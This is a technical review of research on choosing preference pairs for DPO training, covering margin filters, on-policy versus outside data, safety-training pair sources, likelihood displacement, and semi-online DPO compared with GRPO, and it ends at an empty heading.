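In experiments by He and colleagues, the quality of the preferred response mattered more than the margin between the two responses' scores. With the distribution of margins held fixed, training on pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher on average than training on pairs where it scored 6 or less. When they added their filtering rules one at a time with 14,000 pairs, selecting for moderate margins added 0.45 points and selecting for high scores added 1.36.

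They also found that it helps to choose prompts on which five responses from different models get similar scores, with a variance of at most 1.5. This filter overlaps with the limit on margins, because if two of the five scores differ by 4, the variance is at least 1.6. But it added 1.07 points when applied after the other filters, so it must do more than exclude wide gaps. They measured final quality, not likelihood.

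*AIR* seems to contradict *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a model can learn from the difference between two weak responses even if neither is as good as what it already writes. In a toy experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. DPO training with three-heading responses as chosen and two-heading responses as rejected raised this average to 81.1. Supervised training on the same three-heading responses lowered it to 4.4.

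The toy model moved far past its preferred responses, so much of its probability must have gone to texts outside the training data. In delta learning, a model can improve beyond the preferred response only if some probability moves elsewhere. That shift helps only if it is in a useful direction, and it can go much too far, as it did when the toy model produced 81 headings per answer.

The hypothesis also held in a realistic setting. For about 265,000 prompts, Geng and colleagues paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, always labeling the larger model's response as preferred. Training on these pairs raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which has responses from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0.

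To find out how large the gap must be, they built 21 datasets by combining seven Qwen model sizes two at a time. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55, then leveled off. This threshold is an average over a whole dataset, which can still contain many pairs with much wider or negative gaps, whereas He and colleagues sorted individual pairs.

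Gains were also smaller when the preferred responses were worse than those of the model being trained, but once they matched it, their quality stopped mattering much. This may explain part of *AIR*'s result, if preferred responses scoring 6 or less were worse than what Tülu-3-8B-SFT normally writes. Choosing low-scoring pairs also tends to select prompts that every model answers badly, which could hurt separately.

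Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. During training on these datasets, the probability of both preferred and rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good behavior less likely. They describe the fall only for these two datasets, so it is unclear whether falling likelihood distinguishes them from the other 19.

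### Pairs that differ by a minimal edit

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck et al., 2024) provides the strongest evidence for using pairs of similar responses. A stronger model revises a response from the model being trained, changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved more with these pairs than with the other datasets tested. The best model, trained on 32,000 such pairs, gained 7.65 points on MixEval-Hard, a general benchmark.

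A CHES filter would probably discard many of these pairs. If the average embedding of every response has length 1, a pair whose averages have an inner product of 0.9 gets a length-normalized score of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. A near-copy with an inner product of 0.999 gets −0.001, and the filter ranks it as riskier because the score is higher.

But minimal edits have an advantage that CHES does not measure. The two responses are identical up to the first changed token, so the log probabilities of those shared tokens cancel in the DPO loss. If the first change comes at token 150, the first 149 tokens contribute nothing to the gradient, and training concentrates on the correction and what follows it. The rejected response also comes from the model itself, which should keep squeezing mild. Shared words that come after the edit can still lose probability, so Pal and colleagues' warning about pairs with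 a small edit distance applies here.

Revision pairs probably differ from Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs in what the preference label means. Preferring one refusal to another teaches a model almost nothing useful, whereas a revision corrects an actual flaw. If the preferred revision loses probability, some of it may go to other answers without the flaw, which would make the displacement benign. In that case, similar wording within a pair can be harmless or even helpful, provided that the edit improves the answer and good alternatives exist.

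This reconciliation is plausible but untested. The best result also used a new loss that gives developers more control over whether preferred responses gain or lose probability, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the pairs alone. A benchmark gain also does not show that the revisions stayed likely. A more direct test would be to train with plain DPO on revisions with high and low CHES scores and measure both likelihood and quality.

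### Where the disagreements come from

| Study | Pairs it favors | Share used | Evidence on preferred responses' likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Large implicit gaps | 50% of UltraFeedback | None |
| Deng and colleagues | Large margins from two scorers | 10% in the larger models | Fell sharply in runs with large margins and a low β |
| Qi and colleagues | Small or negative implicit gaps | 10% | None |
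| He and colleagues | Score gaps of 2 or 3, preferred score of at least 8 | 30,000 pairs in most tests | None |
| Geng and colleagues | Average quality gap of about 0.55 or more | All pairs, in 21 datasets | Fell on the two datasets that did harm |

**The scorer** explains much of the conflict. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between implicit gaps and reward-model margins on UltraFeedback, so the two measures select different pairs as having a large margin. On TL;DR, pairs with the largest implicit gaps gave worse results than pairs with gaps near zero, while pairs with the largest reward-model margins gave much better results. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reward-model margins and GPT-4 ratings barely predicted which pairs were difficult. Text-embedding similarity explains little here. In the four datasets Geng and colleagues compared in most detail, the average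 cosine similarity between the two responses was between 0.112 and 0.117, although the resulting models' average scores ranged from 59.3 to 63.4. Those embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model, not from the model being trained.

The choice of scorer may also explain the sharpest contradiction. In Deng and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback, training on the pairs with the most negative implicit gaps gave disastrous results. Qi and colleagues' rule ranks such pairs first, yet training on the pairs it selected matched training on the full dataset. Deng and colleagues trained their scorer on a sample of the same data, so a strongly negative gap meant that a label went against the dataset's usual pattern. Qi and colleagues used a model that other developers had already aligned. They got similar results with two other released scorers, but did not try a small one trained on the dataset itself.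 The share of data selected also differed, as Deng and colleagues' 2,000 pairs were only the most extreme 3% of UltraFeedback.

The effect of **label noise** is harder to determine. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset, and performance still dropped when training reached them. They conclude that mislabeling is not the main cause. But reversing every label in a block helps only if most of them are wrong. If 30% were wrong, the reversal would leave 70% wrong. Their own examples of the very hardest pairs include one in which a chatty, rambling answer is labeled as better than a correct "Yes". Still, noise does not always matter much. Geng and colleagues labeled the larger model's response as the better one in each pair. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a slightly lower average score, 62.9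 rather than 63.4.

The best share of data to keep also depends on **the model**. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it rose from 64% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. They conclude that larger models can learn from harder pairs. BeeS fits this pattern on length-controlled win rate. Keeping 10% of the data instead of all of it raised that rate by 6.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by only 0.2 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The raw win rates rose by 5.5 and 2.9 points.

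A filter's apparent benefit can depend on the metric. Selective DPO improved Mistral-7B's chat results, but the model's accuracy on GSM8K was 14.5%, compared with 30.4% for plain DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the loss of difficult math pairs. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised accuracy to 28.6%. Data that improves general quality can also make a model less safe. The Qwen pairs that gave Geng and colleagues their best general result lowered the model's average on six safety benchmarks from 93.2 to 85.5, mostly because the model became easier to jailbreak. The original Tülu 3 data lowered the average to 87.3.

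### Filtering fresh pairs

Filtering is still useful when pairs are regenerated each round. Deng and colleagues ran three rounds of iterative DPO in which the current model wrote five responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and a reward model selected the pair with the widest margin for each prompt. In the filtered version, BeeS kept 5,000 of the 20,000 pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

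| Round | Llama-3-8B, all pairs | Llama-3-8B, BeeS | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, BeeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.64% | 16.35% | 40.51% | 42.20% |
| 2 | 23.06% | 23.79% | 42.51% | 46.40% |
| 3 | 29.03% | 32.31% | 44.51% | 48.49% |

Filtering hurt Llama-3-8B slightly in the first round but helped in every later comparison. By the third round, the filtered models wrote slightly shorter answers, so longer answers do not explain their lead. Deng and colleagues found that pairs with the widest margin under one reward model were often ambiguous under another of similar quality. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored answers exaggerates a reward model's errors, and a second reward model can detect some of them.

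BeeS trained its implicit selector only once, before the first round. The selector's scores stayed useful for three rounds, but the experiment does not test whether a fresh selector would do better or whether the old one would eventually fail. It also does not track the likelihood of preferred responses from one round to the next.

Filtering saves less time than the reduction in data suggests, because the filter needs all 20,000 pairs before it can choose among them. On four A100 graphics processors, generation took about 1.5 hours per round and scoring about 2. Judging from the 9 hours that two passes over all of UltraFeedback took, training on 20,000 pairs would take about 3 hours and training on 5,000 about 45 minutes. Filtering would then cut the time per round by roughly a third, not counting the extra passes for the implicit gap.

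## When do other models' answers work better than the model's own?

A weak model that trains on its own samples mostly sees weak answers. Stronger models write better ones, but the weak model may be very unlikely to produce anything like them. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues compared the two sources and found that the better one depends on the model and its earlier training.

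### Two rounds in four orders

Sun and colleagues trained each model with two rounds of DPO. In each round, the pairs came either from the model at the start of that round or from UltraFeedback, whose responses were written by other models. Both kinds of pairs used the same prompts. The reward model PairRM labeled both, so different labelers cannot explain the results.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through RLHF, while the other four models had received only supervised fine-tuning on chat data. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2, where "own" means the model's own answers and "outside" means UltraFeedback's.

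| Model | Start | Outside | Own | Outside, then outside | Outside, then own | Own, then outside | Own, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
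| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Llama-3 gained more from its own answers at every step. Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia always did better with outside answers, and Phi-2 got worse when it trained on its own answers first. Outside answers helped Zephyr more than twice as much as its own in the first round, but after that round its own answers added 12.5 points, while a second round of outside answers added only 3.0.

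Some of that change probably comes from repetition, because the second outside round apparently reused the same UltraFeedback pairs. Llama-3 gained 3.1 points from these pairs at the start, 2.3 after a round on its own answers, and 0.1 when it had already trained on them. Zephyr's corresponding gains were 12.7, 8.5 and 3.0. But repetition does not explain why Zephyr's own answers became more useful, adding 5.6 points at the start and 12.5 after the outside round.

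Training on other models' answers also increased Zephyr's average answer length from 824 to 1,903 characters, compared with 1,278 after a round of training on its own answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for this, but perhaps not completely.

### Two stages and a test

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the model rarely writes good answers itself, and diverse pairs of answers from other models show it which answers the judge prefers. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", the model writes good answers often enough to learn from its own samples, and answer quality matters more than diversity.

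They tested this on Zephyr with a third dataset, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses to each prompt. These responses came from another model but, like on-policy data, had low diversity. They beat UltraFeedback's preferred answers in about 59% of length-controlled comparisons. In the first round, training on the Llama pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 5.6 for Zephyr's own answers and 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs added 8.6 points, while repeating UltraFeedback added only 3.0.

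In the first round, it made little difference whether Zephyr or Llama-3 had written the pairs. In the second, training on Zephyr's own answers beat training on the Llama pairs by four points, even though Zephyr's win rate at that stage (20.8%) was lower than that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (24.6%). Better answer quality is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage, and on-policy sampling seems to have helped in some other way.

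Sun and colleagues measure "diversity" as the difference between the log probabilities the model gives to the preferred and rejected responses, averaged over pairs. This does not measure how varied the dataset is, and DPO itself changes the number during training. A reader who accepts Razin and colleagues' account could interpret the same result as a benefit of pairs with distinct responses. The experiment cannot settle this because it tracks the difference between the two log probabilities, not whether preferred responses became less likely.

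The two-stage account comes with a test that developers can run before training. The theory behind it imagines an ideal distribution π_G, in which more probable responses are exactly those that the judge prefers:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1\mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

The better data source is the one closer to π_G. Nobody can compute that distance, so Sun and colleagues ask how often a source's probabilities rank two responses in the same order as the judge does. They assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other source's. Under that assumption, the current model always ranks its own response first, so its agreement with the judge is the share of comparisons that its responses win.

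The model writes two responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and PairRM compares each one with two UltraFeedback responses. If the model's responses win more than half of these comparisons, the developer should train on the model's own responses, and otherwise on the UltraFeedback ones. Sun and colleagues estimate that this test takes 3.2% of the compute needed for one pass of DPO training.

The test correctly predicted the better source in 14 of the 15 comparisons in the table, but four of the 15 differences were smaller than 0.6 points, which could easily be chance with 805 test prompts. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. Its responses won 58% of comparisons, but training on outside answers then added 8.5 points, while training on its own added only 5.5. Sun and colleagues explain that Zephyr's responses were actually worse, because they won only 46% of length-controlled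 comparisons with a GPT-4 model as judge. They offered this explanation after the result, and it means the test's result can depend on the judge.

They also repeated the experiment on the first three models with SLiC-HF, a related loss that stops pushing a pair apart once the gap is large enough. The test was right in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, it selected Llama-3's own answers, and training on them cut the win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

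The stages only describe the results, since a model counts as being in the first stage when outside data works better for it. A model's stage also depends on the outside dataset and the judge, so the same model can be in both stages at once, as Sun and colleagues point out.

The test does predict outcomes, but a simpler rule would have got all 15 cases right. That rule uses a model's own answers once its AlpacaEval 2 win rate passes a cutoff between 14% and 20%. The cutoff was chosen with the results already known, but the rule's success suggests that the test mainly detects whether a model already writes better answers than those in UltraFeedback. A fair trial would use new models and an outside dataset of very different quality, where the test and the simpler rule give different predictions.

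### Safety training seems to favor the model's own answers

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared sources of pairs for safety training. They fine-tuned six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on a mix of general and safety data. They then built pairs from the same 10,000 prompts in several ways and trained on each set with DPO for three passes. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if the reply scored 5. Under a second measure, an attack was successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase. The table shows averages over the six models.

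| Preferred and rejected answers | What decides the label | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the model itself | Reward model | 14% | 54% |
| Both from a pool of 11 models, including larger ones | Reward model | 22% | 36% |
| The dataset's original pairs | People | 26% | 74% |
| Both from a pool of six models of similar size | Reward model | 28% | 63% |
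| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | The source | 54% | 77% |
| A larger model's answer over the model's own | The source | 55% | 85% |
| The dataset's preferred answer over the model's own | The source | 57% | 86% |

GPT-4o rated all six models safest after training on their own answers. On the keyword measure, answers from the pool of 11 models worked at least as well as the model's own in every case and better on average. Wang and colleagues single out stronger models' answers as the worst choice for the preferred responses, but the human-chosen answers in the original dataset did just as badly.

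GPT-4o's ratings are also sometimes harsh. When asked for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, a model trained on the dataset's preferred answers gave a general list of what such a script should do, with no code, and GPT-4o rated the reply a 5. The ratings measure willingness to comply more than how useful the answer is to an attacker.

Wang and colleagues believe that pairs from different sources let the model take a shortcut. With GPT-4o's answers as the preferred ones, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from the model's own nearly perfectly. The model may have learned to imitate a style rather than to refuse. The researchers looked for the feature responsible using pairs that set the dataset's preferred answers against a model's own. Attack success was 51% without controls, 49% with matched lengths, 60% after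 removing formatting quirks, and 53% with matched relevance to the prompt. None of the controls solved the problem, and with 100 test prompts, differences of this size are mostly noise.

### Why do the safety results disagree?

By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Razin and colleagues, chat models refused less often after DPO on pairs of their own responses, but not after DPO on pairs of responses from various other models.

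The labels most likely explain the disagreement. In the three worst rows of the table, the label depends only on the answer's source, so the model's own answer is always the rejected one. If the model refused a harmful request, training made that refusal less likely, even when the outside answer was no safer. In Razin and colleagues' outside pairs, by contrast, the preferred answer was always a refusal and the rejected one never was.

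Wang and colleagues describe a variant in which a reward model labels pairs made of GPT-4o's and the model's own answers, but they give no attack success rates for it. The closest comparison is the pool of 11 models, which includes GPT-4o and four larger models. Attack success with that pool was 22%, far below the 54–57% for pairs with fixed labels. Outside answers therefore did much less harm when the label depended on the answers themselves.

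The two experiments probably also differed in how often a pair contained one refusal and one compliant answer. Most of Razin and colleagues' on-policy pairs were two refusals, from which the model learned nothing about when to refuse. Wang and colleagues sampled several answers from each model and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. If a model refuses half the time, independently for each sample, two samples include both a refusal and a compliant answer 50% of the time, and four samples do so 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of their pairs were mixed in this way, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

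The starting models may also have contributed. Razin and colleagues' chat models already refused most unsafe requests, so their refusal rates could fall a long way. Wang and colleagues used base models after a single round of fine-tuning, which probably complied with such requests more often. They do not report attack success rates from before DPO, so it is unclear whether the worst datasets made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer. They also do not track the log probability of preferred answers, so displacement is only a possible cause.

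The results are consistent with each other if the outcome depends on whether the preferred answer is actually safer than the rejected one. The preferred answer was safer in all of Razin and colleagues' outside pairs, and probably in many pairs where a reward model chose between a model's own answers. It was rarely safer when both answers were refusals, and only sometimes safer when answers were labeled preferred or rejected according to their source. A direct test would start from one chat model, use only pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer, and vary only the source of the answers.

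This also removes most of the conflict with Sun and colleagues' results. They never paired another model's answer with the model's own, and they used PairRM to label every pair.

### Do very unlikely preferred answers stop DPO from learning?

A common argument against using other models' answers is that DPO cannot learn from a preferred answer the model would almost never write. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this argument mathematically in *P²-DPO*. Their method trains vision-language models to describe images more accurately, using pairs that the model itself generates from clear and degraded versions of an image.

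DPO weights each pair in proportion to σ(−β[Δ(y_w) − Δ(y_l)]), where Δ(y) is again log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). If the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability close to zero, log π_ref(y_w|x) is a large negative number. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Δ(y_w) then goes to infinity and the weight goes to zero, so the gradient vanishes for the answers from which the model could learn most.

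This cannot happen at the start of training, because the trained model is then identical to the reference model. An answer with a log probability of −1,000 under one has the same log probability under the other, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, Δ is zero for every answer, and every pair has a weight of σ(0) = 0.5. The argument depends on the reference probability shrinking while the trained model's probability stays fixed, which is impossible while the two models are identical.

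The rest of the gradient is not small for unlikely answers either. If a token has probability p, its log probability rises at a rate of 1 − p as its logit rises. That rate is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and almost 1 when p is 0.0001. At the start of training, unlikely preferred answers therefore tend to produce larger gradients than likely ones.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the penalty for drifting from the reference model makes such answers impossible to learn, because it becomes infinite when the reference probability is zero. But a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Suppose an answer has a log probability of −300 under the reference model and the trained model learns to write it 10% of the time. This adds 0.1 × (300 − 2.3), or about 30, to the divergence between the models. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 3 units of reward, which is large but finite.

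In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) describe a more careful version, which they take from 2025 work by Yang and co-authors. They note that the gap between the two answers starts at zero no matter how unlikely the answers are. But when both are very unlikely, the first few updates can change their log probabilities a lot. The gap may then become so wide that the weight collapses before the model has learned a useful distinction.

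DPO can widen the gap between two answers while lowering the probability of both, and this makes displacement permanent for the pair. Suppose the preferred answer's log probability falls by 20 and the rejected one's by 100. The gap is 80, and with β at 0.1 the pair's weight is σ(−8), or about 0.0003. DPO then almost stops training on the pair and does nothing to bring the preferred answer back. Wang and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o's answers probably reached this state quickly, because a pair with a loss near zero also has a weight near zero. This happens when the gap is too easy to widen, which can also be the case for answers that are likely under the model but differ in some obvious way.

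### Bringing outside answers closer to the model

A developer who wants to use outside answers can first train the model to make them more likely. Ren and Sutherland did this in their test of squeezing with a method they call "extend", which applies supervised training to both answers in each pair before DPO. This also makes the rejected answers more likely, but DPO can reverse that because it gives every pair substantial weight until the model separates the two responses.

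They used Qwen1.5-1.8B and their helpful-and-harmless pairs to test whether extend also improves answers. Both versions of the model had two passes of supervised training followed by identical DPO. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku then compared the two versions' answers to about 1,000 test questions.

| Passes of DPO | Extend's win rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Extend's win rate, Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
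| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, extend was slightly worse, as expected after training on rejected answers. After DPO it was better at every stage, although Claude's judgments showed almost no difference after two passes. Both judges rated the extend model higher after four passes than after six, so longer DPO still made it worse.

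Extend is useful evidence about squeezing because it keeps the same outside pairs and changes only how likely they are when DPO begins. Preferred answers still lost likelihood, however. Extend also doubles the number of supervised examples, and no control used the same amount of extra training on other text. The comparison left out degenerate answers, which could hide a difference between the methods in either direction. The win rates come from one small model and one dataset. On UltraFeedback, extend changed likelihoods in a similar way, but Ren and Sutherland report no win rates there.

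Developers normally throw away the solutions a model generates during GRPO training. Tiwari and colleagues use those from a larger "teacher" model to train small "student" models. The student begins with a supervised warm start on only correct solutions to the easiest problems, which the teacher always solved. It then trains with DPO on problems that the teacher sometimes solved and sometimes failed. For each of these problems, the researchers choose the correct solution and the incorrect solution with the highest probability under the teacher, because the same solutions tend to be likely under the student.

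The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, for three students of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher.

| Student | Before training | DPO only | Warm start only | Warm start, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.3% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 55.1% | 60.1% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.8% | 7.4% | 16.7% | 16.6% |

DPO alone barely helped Gemma, which gave the teacher's correct solutions the lowest likelihood of the five students tested. With a smaller teacher, Gemma reached 4.3% after DPO alone and 17.1% after the warm start followed by DPO. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a warm start can make DPO work for students on which DPO alone fails.

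For Gemma, though, the warm start prevented collapse during DPO but did not make DPO useful. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, adding DPO changed Gemma's accuracy from 16.7% to 16.6%. With the smaller teacher, its average over several math benchmarks went from 13.8% to 13.6%. Gemma was also by far the weakest student at math, so low likelihood may not be why DPO failed. Each figure comes from a single training run.

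Another option is to choose outside answers that already have a fairly high likelihood under the model. On the same problems, picking the solutions with the highest likelihood under the teacher raised accuracy over random choice by 1.5 points for supervised training and 1.7 for DPO. GRAPE, an existing method, uses the student's own likelihoods to choose which solutions to imitate. For Gemma, supervised training on GRAPE's choices beat the two-stage recipe by 4.7 points with the smaller teacher and 1.1 with the larger one. GRAPE requires an extra pass over all saved solutions for every new student.

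Developers can also mix the two sources. In *AIR*, He and colleagues score eight responses to each prompt, four sampled at a high temperature from the model being trained and four from a pool of other open models. They recommend this mix alongside their rules on score gaps and high absolute scores. Together, these choices raised the average over six benchmarks by 2.46 points. The gap and score rules account for 1.81 of these, which leaves about 0.65 for mixing if the gains simply add up. That gain is small, but the scores decide which answer is preferred, so the model's own answers can be on either side of a pair. This avoids the fixed labels that did so badly in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

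## How close do iterative and semi-online DPO come to online reinforcement learning?

Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO did about as well as GRPO on most tests when its pairs were refreshed every few updates, while offline DPO did much worse than both. Their study is the most direct comparison of these schedules with online reinforcement learning, but it covers only one 8-billion-parameter model and fairly short answers. In older experiments on programming problems, iterative DPO did much worse than online reinforcement learning and often left the model worse than when it started.

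### The comparison at Meta

Lanchantin and colleagues started every main run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested math problems, whose answers a program can check, separately from open-ended requests, which need a reward model.

The math problems came from NuminaMath, a public collection. The researchers removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems, which left 261,440 problems. For each problem, DPO trained on one randomly chosen correct solution and one randomly chosen wrong one, and GRPO trained on a group of eight solutions.

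The open-ended task used 1,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and training ran for 1,500 updates. The reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses for both methods.

The synchronization intervals were 100, 10 and 1 updates on math. They were 10, 5 and 1 on open-ended requests, because training with an interval of 100 was too unstable there. With 64 problems per update, one pass over the math data would take about 4,000 updates, so even an interval of 100 means about 40 refreshes per pass. One pass over the 1,000 open-ended requests takes about 32 updates. Iterative DPO usually refreshes only after a full pass, but all of these runs refreshed sooner, so the results provide little evidence about training in long rounds.

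The first table gives accuracy on three sets of math problems, with the reported standard errors in parentheses. AMC23 is a small set of problems from a 2023 competition.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
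| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

For open-ended requests, two versions of GPT-4 judged the answers. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
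|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

### The share of the gap closed

A simple measure of progress is a method's improvement over offline DPO divided by GRPO's. The ratio is 100% if the method matches GRPO and higher if it does better.

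| Test | Gap from offline DPO to GRPO, in points | Closed by semi-online DPO | Closed by online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 4.4 | 118% (s = 100), 80% (s = 10) | 114% |
| NuminaMath | 2.4 | 121% (s = 100), 125% (s = 10) | 133% |
| AMC23 | 4.8 | 131% (s = 100), 54% (s = 10) | 85% |
| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | 22.0 | 129% (s = 10), 116% (s = 5) | 136% |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | 16.7 | 126% (s = 10), 134% (s = 5) | 131% |
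| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | 19.7 | 110% (s = 10), 97% (s = 5) | 119% |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | 16.1 | 30% (s = 10), 72% (s = 5) | 76% |

The math percentages are much less certain than they look. If the reported errors are accurate, the MATH500 gap is 4.4 points with a standard error of about 2.1, so the true gap could be from almost nothing to more than 8 points. A percentage of that gap is nearly meaningless, and the AMC23 gap is smaller than its error. NuminaMath is the most informative of the three benchmarks because its gap is about three times its error. Both semi-online schedules scored at least as high as GRPO on it.

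The reported errors of 1.1 to 1.6 points probably describe the spread between single passes over the test, not the uncertainty of the averages. Lanchantin and colleagues averaged accuracy over 50 sampled solutions to each of 500 problems, so random sampling could give the average a standard error of at most about 0.3 points. If so, the differences on MATH500 are not just sampling noise, but they could still change with other problems or a second training run. The researchers report one score per method, without repeated training runs.

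The gaps on open-ended requests are large enough to be meaningful, but the ranking depends on the judge. On Arena-Hard, online DPO scored five points higher than GRPO with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, but four points lower with GPT-4o. The 95% confidence intervals for the two methods do not overlap under GPT-4o. A synchronization interval of 5 also scored almost seven points higher than one of 10 under GPT-4o, but the two hardly differed under GPT-4-1106. The table as a whole suggests that online DPO is about as good as GRPO, but not that it is better.

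On math, some of the improvement over offline DPO may come from refreshing the reference model rather than from fresh pairs. The semi-online and online runs refreshed it, which lets a model move further from its starting point, while the offline run kept it frozen. On open-ended requests, fresh pairs gave much better results even though all DPO runs kept the reference frozen, so the gains there did not require refreshing it.

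GRPO may also have had room to improve, because Lanchantin and colleagues used the same learning rate for it as for DPO. They did try other group sizes on math, and accuracy on MATH500 was 55.7% with four solutions per problem, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve.

DPO did not seem to lose much by discarding most of the sampled solutions. Math performance did not change substantially when the researchers trained on every pair of a correct and a wrong solution, or when they also added the GRPO loss.

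The choice of training data mattered more than the choice between online DPO and GRPO. Online DPO on open-ended requests alone lowered MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Further training of that model on math raised its accuracy to 54.7% and its Arena-Hard score, with GPT-4o as judge, from 50.4 to 62.3. This 11.9-point gain on Arena-Hard is about three times GRPO's lead over online DPO on the same test.

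### Did preferred responses stay likely?

Lanchantin and colleagues report that the log probabilities of preferred responses did not fall substantially in their math runs. They also added a supervised term for the preferred response to semi-online and online DPO, but it brought no benefit. Such a term had raised accuracy by 11 points in Pang and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, where the model trained for thousands of updates on the same pairs. Frequent refreshing had probably already removed most of the problem that the term was meant to fix.

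But a stable average log probability over changing responses is weak evidence that the responses preferred early in training stayed likely. The expected log probability of a response sampled from a model equals minus the entropy of its distribution over responses, a measure of how varied they are. If the model's responses become less varied, new ones therefore have higher log probabilities on average.

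Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 correct solutions to a problem. Each solution it writes has a log probability of about −6.9. If training concentrates the probability evenly on 10 of them, each solution it then writes has a log probability of about −2.3. Training metrics would show preferred responses becoming more likely, even though 990 of the original solutions had become almost impossible.

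Entropy fell sharply in these math runs, so the average log probability could stay stable even if earlier preferred responses became much less likely. That would be harmless if the remaining solutions were just as good. Lanchantin and colleagues did not rescore old pairs with later models, and they do not describe how these log probabilities changed on open-ended requests, where DPO made its largest gains.

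### How online DPO fails

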